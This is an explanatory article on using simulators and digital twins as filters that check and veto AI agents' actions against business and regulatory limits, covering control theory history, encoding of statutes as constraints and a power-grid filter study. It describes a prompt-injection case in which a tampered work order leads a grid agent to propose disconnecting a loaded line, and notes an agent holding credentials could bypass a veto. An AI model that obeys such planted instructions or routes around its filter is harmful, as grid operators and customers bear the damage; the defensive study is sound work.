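# Using a simulator to block agent actions that would breach business or regulatory limits

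## What it means to use a simulator as a filter on an agent's actions

A simulator can serve as a safety check on an AI agent. Before the agent's chosen action reaches a real business or plant, a model of that business or plant predicts what the action would do. A separate program then allows the action only if the predicted result stays within stated limits, such as a legal maximum on revenue or emissions. Control engineers and computer scientists developed most of the parts of this method between the 1990s and about 2020, for factories, aircraft and robots. People have only recently applied them to agents that run on language models, and most of the direct tests have taken place in simulations.

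### One pass through the loop

An agent is a program that chooses actions on a real system. Many current agents run on a language model, while others learned through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. A simulator is a computable model that predicts the state of a system after an action. A digital twin is a simulator that is continually updated with data from one particular real system. For example, a general model of water networks is a simulator, and it becomes a digital twin when it represents one town's network and is kept up to date with that town's reservoir levels. A constraint is a limit written precisely enough for a program to decide whether a predicted state or course of events meets it. The filter sits between the agent and the system and releases or blocks each proposed action. A veto is a decision by the filter to block an action.

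A hypothetical network company sells 10 million units a year at £10 each, earning £100 million. A regulatory cap, which is a maximum set by law or by a regulator, limits its annual revenue to £102 million. An agent chooses the tariff and proposes £10.50. The proposal goes to the filter instead of the billing system. The filter starts a rollout, which is one run of the simulator forward from the current state under the proposed action. The length of time the rollout simulates is its horizon, here a year. The company's twin uses a demand elasticity of -0.7, meaning that a 1% rise in price cuts the quantity sold by 0.7%. The new tariff is 5% higher, so the twin predicts that sales will fall by 3.5%, to 9.65 million units. At £10.50 each, those units would bring in £101.3 million, which is below the cap, so the filter releases the tariff.

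If the agent had proposed £11, the twin would have predicted £102.3 million and the filter would have vetoed the price. The company then needs a fallback for the system to follow after a veto, such as continuing to charge £10 or asking the agent for another proposal.

The twin predicts that the £10.50 tariff will come in only £0.7 million under the cap, and the elasticity behind that prediction is an estimate. If customers respond more weakly than the twin assumes, the tariff can breach the cap. The difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real system does is called model error. To allow for it, the operator keeps a margin between the predicted value and the limit. Releasing an action that breaches a limit is a false acceptance, and vetoing one that would have complied is a false block. A wider margin reduces false acceptances but increases false blocks.

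*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes the same cycle for data centres and optical networks, in which agents make decisions using measurements of the system's state, the decisions are tested in digital twins, and other software carries them out within set constraints. This is a proposed design, and such designs are much easier to find than measurements of how well they perform.

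### When a rule is enough

Many limits can be enforced without a simulator. If the regulator capped the price at £10.60, one line of code could enforce the cap, because the agent proposes the price directly. Some limits on sequences of actions are almost as easy to enforce. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), gives the example of a rule that forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file. Enforcing it takes one bit of memory to record whether the program has read a file. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, mention a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds after opening, which can be enforced with a clock.

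Revenue is harder to check because it depends on how much customers buy as well as on the price the agent sets. A crude rule could multiply the proposed price by last year's volume. At £10.50 this gives £105 million, which is over the cap, so the rule would veto the price. The rule errs on the safe side as long as a higher price doesn't increase sales, but it blocks every tariff above £10.20, whereas the twin would pass tariffs up to about £10.80. The twin therefore lets the company charge up to about 60 pence more, but tariffs in that extra range comply with the cap only if customers cut back as the twin predicts.

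The company also cannot wait and measure, because by the time the accounts show £103 million, the customers have paid. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge, while its present state still looks normal. A monitor that detects only falling would react too late. A simulator is worth using where a limit applies to a consequence of the action and that consequence becomes visible too late to undo.

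The distinction between an action and its consequences matters for language-model agents because their actions are pieces of text. *From Refusal to Recovery*, a 2026 conference paper by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, considers a shopping assistant that must keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. The paper defines the limit by how far the balance is from that threshold, regardless of the wording of the assistant's output. The text of an order for a joystick is harmless, but the purchase could still take the balance below the limit, so checking the order requires predicting its effect on the account.

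### Two meanings of "before deployment"

Using a simulator to vet an agent "before deployment" can mean two things. In the tariff example, the agent is already at work, and the filter checks each action just before execution. But a company might also test the whole agent before connecting it to the billing system. This tests the agent's decision rule, which maps situations to actions. The testers run the agent through a few thousand simulated years, with mild winters and slumps in demand, and count how often revenue exceeds the cap.

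A filter has a narrow task because it checks an action the agent has actually proposed, starting from the company's actual state. But it must finish before the action is due, and it can't detect anything that happens after the period it simulates. A release test can use weeks of computing time and reveal patterns in the agent's behavior that only show over a long run of decisions. But the testers have to guess which situations the agent will meet, and the test can't block actions once the agent is live.

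Schneider observes that a program needs no enforcement while it runs, and so no filter, if someone can prove in advance that it will not break the rule. No number of simulated years amounts to such a proof, because simulation samples situations instead of covering them all. Proofs are also scarce for the programs that people worry about. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, describe formal verification of sophisticated controllers at design time as typically intractable. This is why there is interest in checks that stay in place after release.

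### Where the idea comes from

The first direct precursor was designed to protect against faulty software upgrades. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described factories that kept outdated control software because one bad change could halt production. The standard safeguard, having several computers vote on each output, did not help because new software on a minority of the computers would always be outvoted, while a bug in new software on the majority would always win. They proposed the Simplex architecture, in which a complex new controller runs the plant while a simple, trusted one is ready to take over.

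Simplex contributed the idea of judging a command by the state it leads to. Often nobody can establish whether a complex controller's command is correct. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, argues that this is unnecessary if one can establish that the system will stay stable from the resulting state. The architecture rejects a command that might lead to instability and otherwise accepts it without proof that it is correct. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose complex main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the 747's older and simpler control laws, can handle. Another is a hospital pump that lets patients press a button for more morphine and must be safe even though the patient's behavior can't be verified.

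The recoverable region, as Maderbacher and colleagues call it, is the set of states from which the trusted controller can still keep the plant within its limits. The switch to that controller must happen before the plant leaves this region. They complain that much of the Simplex literature assumes a verified trusted controller and a correctly timed switch, even though skipping that verification forfeits the whole guarantee. The same concern applies to tariffs. Going back to £10 is a safe fallback only while enough of the year remains for it to keep the total under the cap. Simplex is still in use, now around neural networks. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design in which the learned components and the safety-critical functions run in strongly isolated halves of one chip.

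Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a program step by step, and halts it when it is about to break a rule, can enforce only what logicians call safety properties. These are rules that some "bad thing" never happens, where any violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing that follows can repair it. "Revenue this year never exceeds £102 million" is a safety property, but "Every customer eventually gets connected" is not, because however long a customer has waited, the connection may still come.

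Schneider's analysis also yields conditions that any filter has to meet. Every relevant step must pass through the monitor, the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor, and the monitor must be able to stop what it is watching. The last condition fails more often than one might expect. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, which a monitor can't enforce because halting the program doesn't stop time from passing. Likewise, vetoing a tariff does not stop customers from using electricity. A filter that blocks everything trivially satisfies every safety property, so perfect compliance alone does not show that a filter is good.

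Schneider defined his monitors as having no information about what might happen next. He remarked that such information would make an enforcement mechanism more powerful, but left open how much. A simulator can provide similar information about the surrounding system, though not about the agent's own code. The next two steps in the history use this information.

In a 2018 AAAI conference paper, Alshiekh and colleagues brought forecasting to reinforcement learning with a component they called a shield. The designer writes the limits in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until", and supplies a coarse model of the environment with finitely many states. Before the agent takes its first step, an algorithm treats the limits and the model as a game in which the environment may make the worst possible moves, and finds the states from which the system can always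 stay within the limits. The shield then forbids exactly those actions that would take the system out of this set of states. It can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or check the action the agent chooses and replace it only if it is unsafe. The guarantee holds however the agent learns, provided the coarse model allows for everything the real environment can do. Building a model that faithful is hard in practice.

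A shield of this type does its reasoning in advance. The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, which reached its journal form in 2021, does it afresh at every step, and it is the closest relative of the tariff filter. Write $u_{\mathcal L}$ for the action the agent proposes, $x_i$ for the predicted state after $i$ steps and $f$ for the model. In the simplified version, which takes the model to be accurate wherever the plan goes, the filter searches for a plan $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that solves

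$$\min \|u_{\mathcal L} - u_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \quad x_i \in \mathbb{X}, \quad u_i \in \mathbb{U}, \quad x_N \in \mathcal{S}.$$

The filter searches for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The plan must keep every predicted state and action within the limits $\mathbb{X}$ and $\mathbb{U}$ for $N$ steps and end in a set $\mathcal{S}$ where a known controller can keep the system safe from then on. If the proposed action can start such a plan, the filter lets it through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest action that can, so an agent that proposes charging £11 would end up charging about £10.80. If the search fails, the system follows the rest of the last plan that worked.

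The full version allows for a model learned from data. The real state stays within a band around the predicted state with a chosen probability, and the filter tightens the limits by a margin calculated from that band. The demonstration used a simulated pendulum. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the model, and Wabersich and Zeilinger warned in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that minor deviations from them can make the filter fail. They added a recovery procedure for that case.

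Pandya and colleagues have since applied the method to language-model agents. They object that existing guardrails usually respond to danger by refusing to act, when refusing to steer can itself make a car hit an obstacle. Their filter therefore has a monitor that detects unsafe actions and a fallback that proposes safe ones. One small language model does both. It is trained on the outcomes of actions to estimate how close the agent would come to failure if it did its best from then on, so the filter needs no explicit rollout for each proposed action. In their tests, the monitor predicted trouble more accurately than guardrails trained on textual proxies for harm, without reducing task performance. All the test settings (driving, online shopping and advice to a driver) were simulated, so the results don't show how well the monitor would work in conditions unlike those it was trained on.

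### An industry body's version

In February 2026, an industry working group called for separating the proposal of an action from its execution. *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, by Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, sets out the group's ten "laws" for industrial agents. The group is part of the Digital Twin Consortium, which has over 200 members from companies, universities and government. One of the framework's core requirements reads: "The agent proposes. Something validates against constraints. Only validated actions execute." Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley want a digital twin to do the validating because twins already hold a current model of the plant and its operating limits, and because an operator could change a limit once in the twin instead of separately in fifty agents.

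That is a reasonable engineering argument, and it agrees with what Schneider and Sha asked for. But the validation it describes does less than a rollout. The twin checks the current state, the active constraints and the rules of the domain, and a table of rules attached to live data could do that without predicting anything. Such a validator could enforce a price cap but not a revenue cap.

The authors also state that the approach already works in production, including in hospitals, factories and power plants, but they give no test results, such as the number of vetoes, the rate of false acceptances or a comparison with a plant that lacks the check. The Consortium's members include technology providers, and the authors advise agent developers to consider partnering with digital twin vendors. A disclaimer adds that the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily the Consortium's. The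 manifesto documents what some people in the industry want from agents, but it is not evidence that using a simulator as a filter stops harmful actions.

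## How business rules and regulations are written as constraints

A filter can enforce a limit only after someone has turned it into a calculation. In the tariff example, the revenue cap was a number, £102 million a year. With real rules, someone usually also has to decide what to measure, over what period, from what date and with what exceptions. A better simulator cannot correct a mistake in these decisions, because it would still be predicting the wrong quantity.

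### From a statute to a test

South Korean companies get benefits in tax, finance and procurement while they count as small or medium enterprises (SMEs), which requires staying within certain size limits. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) wrote these rules as a program and compared its answers with the status that listed companies disclosed in their annual reports, across 10,901 cases. A company may lawfully exceed the limits, since they are conditions for a benefit. But they have the same parts as a cap on prices or emissions, and a company whose agent accepts large orders might want to know which order would make it lose SME status.

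The programmer first needs to know what to measure. The main test uses revenue in won, averaged over three years, and an annex to the government's decree explains how to add the revenue of affiliated companies. Suppose a company's ceiling is 100 billion won and it earned 90 billion and 95 billion in the previous two years. It can earn 115 billion this year before its average passes 100 billion. A program that checked only this year's revenue would start blocking orders 15 billion won too early.

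The ceiling itself depends on the industry and the date. The decree's table has 44 industry rows, and the government raised the ceilings in 16 of them in 2025. Total assets must also stay below 500 billion won. With $R_t$ for revenue in year $t$ and $L$ for the ceiling in the table, the two size tests are

$$\frac{R_t + R_{t-1} + R_{t-2}}{3} \le L(\text{industry}, \text{date}) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{assets} < 500 \text{ billion won}.$$

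As an exception, a company that outgrows the limits can get a three-year grace period, but only once. Also, when revenue tests replaced the limits on staff and capital in 2015, companies that had qualified under the old rules kept their status until 31 March 2018, even if they exceeded the new ceilings. This provision is in the addenda at the end of the decree, so a programmer who read only the main text would miss it. Bae's program matched the companies' disclosures in 83–86% of cases without the provision and in 89–90% with it. Companies can also misjudge their own status, so not every remaining mismatch is an error in the program.

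Someone also has to decide what happens on a breach. Under the statute, the company loses its status, but that doesn't settle what a filter should do with an order that would cause the loss. It could veto the order, warn a manager or just record the prediction. *ActPlane* (2026) reports that 607 written policies for software agents were translated into enforceable rules. Of the resulting clauses, 66% only notify someone, 29% block the action and 5% shut the program down.

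### The main mathematical forms

The simplest constraint puts a maximum on a number that a program computes from the current state $s$ and the proposed action $a$:

$$C(s, a) \le \epsilon.$$

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for cooling in data centres, where $C$ can be a temperature and $\epsilon$ the highest temperature the operator allows. For the tariff, $C$ is the predicted revenue for the year and $\epsilon$ is £102 million. When the limit applies to the next state, $C$ uses the simulator to predict that state and returns the relevant number from it.

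A single number cannot always show whether a state is still recoverable. Take a tank that must not fill above 5 metres. The inflow raises the level by 5 centimetres a minute, and the valve takes 10 minutes to close. At 4.7 metres with the valve open, the tank is still within its limit, but it may overflow before anyone can stop the flow. The operator can deal with this by defining a safe set $\mathcal{S}$, here all the states with the valve shut and a level of at most 5 metres, or with the valve open and a level of at most 4.5 metres. The constraint is that the predicted next state $f(s,a)$ must belong to the set:

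$$f(s, a) \in \mathcal{S}.$$

The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger uses a set of this kind for the end of each plan.

Rules about timing and order apply to a whole course of events, and temporal logic can express them. Suppose that every price rise requires at least 30 days' notice. With $\mathbf{G}$ for "at every moment" and $\mathbf{O}_{\ge 30}$ for "at some moment at least 30 days ago", the rule is

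$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{rise} \rightarrow \mathbf{O}_{\ge 30}\,\text{notice}).$$

This looks only backwards, so a log of past notices is enough to check it. A company might also require complaints to be below 200 a week at some point in the eight weeks after a rise. With $\mathbf{F}_{\le 8}$ for "at some moment in the next eight weeks", that becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{rise} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 8}\,(\text{complaints} < 200)).$$

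The filter must now simulate at least eight weeks ahead. Without the deadline, this would be one of the "eventually" rules that Schneider showed no monitor can enforce.

The last form limits the probability of a breach to some small $\delta$:

$$\Pr\,(C > \epsilon) \le \delta.$$

In the £10.50 tariff example, suppose the company's analysts treat the elasticity as normally distributed around -0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Revenue exceeds the cap if the true elasticity is weaker than about -0.57, which has a probability of roughly 10%. If the company accepts only a 5% chance of a breach, the filter blocks £10.50, even though the central prediction complies, and the highest price it allows is about £10.45. The constraint must also specify the period that the probability covers, because a 1% chance of a breach each day gives a 97% chance of at least one breach in a year, if the days are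 independent.

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system called Pro2Guard that estimates such probabilities for language-model agents. It models the agent's behavior as a Markov chain, a set of possible states with a probability for each move between them, and calculates how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state. A statutory maximum is still normally absolute, with no 5% allowance, and $\delta$ is the risk the company accepts because it cannot predict perfectly.

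### Hard limits and costs

Each of these forms sets what engineers call a hard limit, which the agent may not breach no matter how much it would gain. A soft limit allows a breach but applies a penalty, which the agent weighs against its other objectives.

Suppose a data centre has a permit for 1,000 cubic metres of water a day, and a new computing job would earn £6,000 but push consumption 100 cubic metres over the permit. If the penalty in the agent's objective is £20 per cubic metre, the breach costs £2,000 and the agent takes the job. Cruzes (2026), in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, argues on these grounds that carbon and water limits should be hard: "A penalty term cannot enforce a legal maximum; only a hard constraint can." A steep enough penalty can in fact enforce a limit, and anything above £60 per cubic metre would stop this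 job. But whoever sets the penalty would have to know in advance the most that any breach could be worth, so in practice Cruzes is right.

A drawback of hard limits is that sometimes no action satisfies all of them. Cruzes treats this as useful information because it shows that the site needs more infrastructure or less work. That helps with planning, but a live filter still needs a fallback for when no action is allowed.

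A single regulation can mix hard and soft limits. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Bahsoon and colleagues, 2023) simulates a warehouse where 15 robots carry goods and 9 people load them. It starts from ISO 3691-4, an international safety standard under which driverless trucks "shall stop before contact" with a stationary person. The same clause makes an exception for someone who steps into the truck's path. The standard also lets trucks adjust their detection zones to speed, direction and load, which leaves the designer a good deal of choice.

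The team split the requirement into two mandatory goals. Robots must make an emergency stop to avoid collisions, and they must slow down near people for added protection. The team left the twin to tune the distance at which robots slow down. In the simulation, a robot with a top speed of 1 metre a second drops to half that when a person, an obstacle or another robot comes within $y$ metres. The twin tries several values of $y$ and scores each separately for safety and productivity.

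The safest distance was 3 metres when orders arrived every 50 seconds and 4.5 metres when they arrived every 15 seconds. A distance of 1 metre was the most productive at either pace. At the faster pace, 3 metres gave quicker deliveries than 4.5, so someone had to decide how much delivery time the extra safety was worth. At the slower pace, 3 metres was both safer and more productive than 4.5, perhaps because slow robots spend longer among people. The study ran entirely in simulation, with no physical warehouse for comparison, so it did not test what happens when the twin is wrong.

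This kind of tuning is reasonable for a distance that the standard leaves open, but it would be a mistake to treat the duty to stop the same way. Zhang and colleagues also offer a weighted sum of safety and productivity as an overall score. If contact with a person counted only as part of that sum, enough fast deliveries could offset it in the score.

### Rules that need no forecast

Many business rules are about what the agent is allowed to do and what it has already done. For example, a rule may depend on whether the agent has the authority to issue refunds, whether the customer has confirmed the order, whether the agent looked up the account before changing it, or whether the plant is in a mode that permits the command. A filter can check all of these from records, without a simulator.

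In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the safety and security requirements in three agent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), covering areas such as airline bookings and medical records. They judged that conventional program checks could enforce 74% of the requirements, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks. One example reads: "If any portion of the flight has already been flown, the agent cannot help." Program checks could probably enforce a smaller share of the limits for a power plant or a pricing desk, where more of them concern the consequences of actions.

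Programmers can write such checks in an ordinary language, but several groups have built rule languages that are easier to read and to audit. In *AgentSpec*, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response. In this format, a cap of £10.60 on the price would look like this:

```
rule @price_cap
trigger change_tariff
check price_above(10.60)
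enforce stop
end
```

The response can also be to ask a person, take a different action specified in advance, or have the language model reconsider. With hand-written rules, a robot agent carried out none of the benchmark's dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. Without the rules, it had completed up to 79% of them in some categories. Its success on harmless tasks fell from 59% to 54% with the rules in place. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmark, so the result shows that the rule language can express those limits but gives little evidence about hazards the rule-writer did not foresee.

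LeanGuard can express a wider range of limits. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built it on Lean, a programming language that can also be used to check mathematical proofs. Each LeanGuard rule is a permit, a requirement or a prohibition. An action goes ahead only if a permit covers it, it meets every applicable requirement and no prohibition applies. Missing data counts as a reason to block. Rules can also depend on the order of events. The operator "previous" refers to the last relevant event, "once" to any earlier one, and "since" to a condition that has held continuously from some earlier event. A rule can therefore let the agent change an order only if it has already read that order.

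LeanGuard's designers proved that the guard releases an action only if the action satisfies the rules as written. They tested it on customer-service tasks with five language models. Without the guard, the agents carried out at least 33 actions that the rules forbid, and with it they carried out none. Average task success fell from 72.7% without the guard to 68.9% when the guard only refused an action, and to 70.9% when it also gave the reason. Many of the 1,702 blocked actions could be judged without a forecast, including 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed and 268 actions that concerned something the customer did not own. The proof protects the real system only if Schneider's conditions hold and the guard's information about that system is true.

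Some rule languages handle sequences less easily. Cedar, an access-control language from Amazon Web Services, does not keep a record of earlier actions. This restriction matters because 28% of the 607 policies in *ActPlane* depend on an earlier event, and 214 contain an exception introduced by "unless".

### When a language model writes the rules

Writing hundreds of rules by hand is slow, so one option is to have a language model write them. In *ActPlane*, a group of agents translated all 607 policies in 34 minutes, but it is harder to show that such translations are accurate than that they are fast.

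Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, write AgentSpec rules from examples. Their abstract reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% for the robot tasks. This would mean that nearly all the tasks the rules stopped were dangerous, but that the rules let through 29% of the dangerous ones (false acceptances). However, a results table in the paper gives 95.56% as the share of dangerous scenarios that the rules caught, which is incompatible with a recall of 71%. The true miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 29%. In driving, where the model had no worked examples of dangerous scenarios, its rules prevented law-breaking in five of eight scenarios.

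It is just as easy to write rules that are too strict. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar. One language model wrote the rules, software checked them for syntax errors and contradictions, and another model judged whether they kept the original meaning. When the team replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks under three configurations, the rules blocked 89 of 89, 79 of 84 and 85 of 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

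Mondl and colleagues present this as strong coverage. It looks to me more like a filter that blocks almost all useful work.

The two rules that were triggered most often require the agent to restate which patient is involved and to get confirmation before any change. The benchmark used for the recordings has no safety policy of its own that would require either step. The study measured coverage and did not test whether the agents could still complete their tasks under these rules.

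*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested this on airline tasks. Only three of ten machine-translated rule sets let the agent complete every held-out trial. Seven of the eight failures the paper analyses came from one task, in which the customer explained a cancellation in words the rules did not cover.

The most troublesome mistakes are those that leave the program running normally. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a small trial in which a language model from January 2024 translated four legal statements into code. Three of the translations ran and looked plausible but were wrong, and one of them contained a check that every case passed. The paper acknowledges that newer models will do better. But *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), which covers an article of the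 EU's data protection law, also found recurring changes to the scope of legal terms and concluded that expert review is essential. For now, a language model is a good way to get a first draft that a lawyer can correct.

### How specifications fail

A filter can work as designed and still release a harmful action because nobody encoded the relevant limit. The tariff filter vetoes a price of £11, but it would release £14, a 40% rise, if the twin applies the same elasticity to much larger increases. The twin would then predict that sales fall to 7.2 million units and revenue to £100.8 million, which is under the cap. The company needs a second limit, on the price itself.

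Compliance figures can be misleading when some rules have no check. Hong and colleagues recorded no violations on the medical tasks once their hand-written checks were in place, but those checks covered only 23 of the 88 rules. The broader rule set of Mondl and colleagues flagged 167 of 300 runs made under the same checks, though some of those flags may be due to its strictness. One remedy is to go through the written policy line by line with lawyers and operating staff and record which rules have no check. Another is to block any action that is not explicitly permitted. Sankar and colleagues tried this in a second set of tests, giving the agent permission only to read data. The success rate of direct attacks on the agent fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. A list of permitted actions would also not catch the £14 tariff, because changing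 the price is part of the agent's job.

In other cases a limit exists but measures the wrong thing. The warehouse score depends on each worker's distance from the nearest approaching robot, while the standard requires the robot to stop before contact. A robot 2 metres away gets the same score at full speed as at half speed, although it needs more room to stop at full speed. One version of the score averages over all nine workers, so if a robot is touching one of them and the rest are far from danger, the warehouse scores 89%. Zhang and colleagues used the lowest individual score in their experiments, which avoids the averaging problem but still ignores speed.

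The usual safeguard is to run the program on cases with known answers. Bae cites an encoding of French income tax that passed all 476 usable tests written by the tax administration's lawyers for 2018. Past rulings and official decisions can also be used as test cases. Bae mainly argues that someone other than the program's writer should supply the answers, because otherwise the tests will repeat any misreading in the code.

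Some legal terms, such as "fair" and "misleading", have no agreed computation. Hong and colleagues found benchmarks that require agents to refuse anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Germany sets minimum volumes for hospitals, but whether a hospital below the threshold keeps its entitlement can depend on whether insurers have "justified substantial doubts". In the decisions that Bae examined, the share of such hospitals that kept it rose from 34% to 64%. A programmer can encode the threshold, but not the judgement about doubts. Replacing a vague term with a number, such as calling prices fair if they differ by less than 5% between customers, only creates another proxy.

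The program should handle the clear cases and refer the rest to a person. When AgentSpec was tested on computer code, its rules flagged 333 programs by the paper's counts, and the authors, acting as inspectors, released 58 of them as harmless. A person can correct false blocks this way, but only while there are few enough referrals to read properly. The inspector also never sees an action that the rules failed to flag.

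Finally, code becomes outdated if it isn't updated when the law changes. Bae found that applying the previous year's law to US income tax returns changed the tax by at least 1% on half of them. Older rules can still matter after a change, as the Korean transitional provision kept old statuses valid for three years after the new rules took effect. The program therefore has to store every version of a rule with the dates on which it applies, and select the version by the date of the case. It also helps if lawyers can find the code that a change affects. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Catala, a programming language for legislation that places each piece of code beside the legal text it implements.

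Even with the right version, lawyers may disagree about its meaning. For example, it is unclear whether companies that the Korean provision protected could still claim the ordinary grace period after March 2018. The two readings give different answers in 189 of Bae's cases. The companies' disclosures match Bae's reading in 130 of those, which is evidence of how companies applied the rule but does not settle the law. A company can encode both readings, use the filter's decision when they agree, and send the case to a lawyer when they differ.

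## How a proposed action is checked, released or blocked

Once the limits exist as code, the filter needs a procedure for applying them to each action. Rafy (2026) describes one step by step for TwinGridShield, a filter for language-model agents that help run a power transmission network. In Rafy's example of what the filter should stop, a tampered work order tells the agent to disconnect a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The agent then issues a correctly formed command for a line that exists. Nothing in the text of the command looks wrong, but carrying it out could overload other lines or cut off part of the network.

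### From command to verdict

The agent can change a generator's output, disconnect a line, cut off a fraction of the load at one point in the network, or do nothing. Each of the four commands has fixed fields, such as the name of a generator and a number of megawatts. The first check confirms that the fields are complete, the equipment exists and the numbers are in range.

The filter then takes a read-only snapshot of the grid's current state, applies the command to the snapshot and solves a DC power flow. This is a simplified calculation of how power spreads through the network and, despite its name, engineers use it for alternating-current grids. It treats the size of the voltage as constant everywhere and ignores losses. The flow on the line between points $i$ and $j$ then depends only on the voltage angles $\theta$ at its two ends and on its susceptance $b$, which measures how easily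 the line carries power:

$$f_{ij} = b_{ij}\,(\theta_i - \theta_j).$$

Power into and out of each point must balance, which gives a set of linear equations for the angles.

In a hypothetical grid, three identical lines join towns A, B and C in a triangle, and a power station at A supplies 90 megawatts to C. The route through B is twice as long as the direct one, so it carries 30 megawatts while the direct line carries 60. If the agent proposes opening (disconnecting) the direct line, all 90 megawatts go through B in the snapshot. Each line is rated for 80 megawatts, so both remaining lines are overloaded in the predicted state.

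The last step compares the predicted state with a safe set $\mathcal{S}$. In Rafy's set the network stays connected, the equations have a solution, every line is within its rating and every generator is within its range. Load cuts must also stay within two budgets, one for the total and one for critical customers. With $x$ for the current state, $a$ for the command and $\hat f$ for the model, the release rule is

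$$G(x,a) = \mathbb{1}[\text{schema}(a)] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat f(x,a) \in \mathcal{S}].$$

Each indicator function $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 if false. The filter releases the command only if both equal 1. Otherwise it blocks the command, lists the limits the command would have breached, and passes the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller. It also logs every decision with a digest calculated from the entry and the previous digest, so altering an old entry changes the digests that follow.

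The rule does not depend on the agent's reasons, so it applies equally to a malicious work order and an honest mistake. It also does not check whether a permitted action serves a legitimate purpose. An attacker who only wanted to raise costs could have the agent shift output to expensive generators, as long as every line stayed within its rating.

### What the proof covers

Rafy's Proposition 1 states that no released command takes the grid outside the encoded safe set. This holds if every request to the equipment passes through the filter, the equipment executes only what the filter releases, and the model predicts exactly the quantities that the limits refer to.

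The filter releases a command only if the predicted state is in the safe set. Because the model is exact, the actual state is then in the safe set too. Every command must pass through the filter to reach the equipment, so no command takes the grid outside the set.

The proof is short because the proposition follows almost directly from its assumptions. The same argument would hold for the tariff filter or any other filter whose simulator is never wrong. The proposition is still useful as a list of what an operator has to verify, but no real model satisfies the third item.

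*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys filters that rely on a more realistic assumption, which is that the model predicts a range of outcomes containing whatever the real system does. The filter checks the whole range, so it may block some safe actions, but it never releases an unsafe one as long as the range is wide enough to include the real outcome.

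Like the shields described earlier, these filters release an action only if the system can still stay within the limits afterwards, in this case until the end of the task. TwinGridShield checks only one action against one snapshot, so it could release a command that leaves the grid just inside its limits with no permitted way to respond when demand rises. Rafy says the study does not cover sequences of actions, voltage limits or cascading failures.

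### A perfect score against its own model

Rafy tested the filter on the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard test network with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 lines. The standard case has no line ratings tight enough for the test, so Rafy assigned some. A random process stood in for the agent, with no language model involved. It chose an unsafe command with a probability of 84% in each of 500 trials that represented an attack and 6% in each of 500 normal trials.

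The attack trials produced 421 unsafe proposals. Releasing everything let through all 421, as did checking only the commands' format. A text filter for suspicious phrases let through 210. TwinGridShield let through none, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.76%, and blocked no safe commands.

This result shows that the code works as intended, but not that the filter would keep a grid safe. Rafy labelled each command as safe or unsafe using the same power-flow model, grid state, ratings and limits that the filter then used to judge it, so the label and the filter's decision could differ only if the code had a bug. The interval of up to 0.76% reflects the limited number of trials and does not allow for the model being wrong. Rafy says that the test verifies the implementation, and reports that the filter accepted unsafe commands as soon as the model differed from the simulated grid.

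The set-up also explains the other methods' scores. Every unsafe command was designed to have a valid format, so a format check could not have caught any. The text filter let through about half because only two of the four attack styles contained the phrases it looked for.

Across all 1,000 trials, the filter blocked 461 commands: 330 for overloading lines, 66 for cutting off part of the network and 65 for exceeding the load-cutting budgets. A simple rule could have caught those last 65 using only the current load and some arithmetic. Detecting the overloads required the power-flow calculation, because opening one line changes the flow on others. The check took no more than 0.44 milliseconds in 95% of cases, but the test grid had only 14 connection points, far fewer than a national grid model.

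### Why the agent must not hold the keys

The first two assumptions of the proposition concern access. In Rafy's design, the agent has no credentials for the control system and can only submit proposals to the filter. If it had credentials, it could bypass a veto by sending the command directly to the control system.

This matters more for language-model agents than for ordinary software because the agents act on text that strangers may have written. Rafy assumes that an attacker controls some of what the agent reads and knows the command format, and can therefore make the agent propose any valid command. The design tolerates this because the agent can only propose commands.

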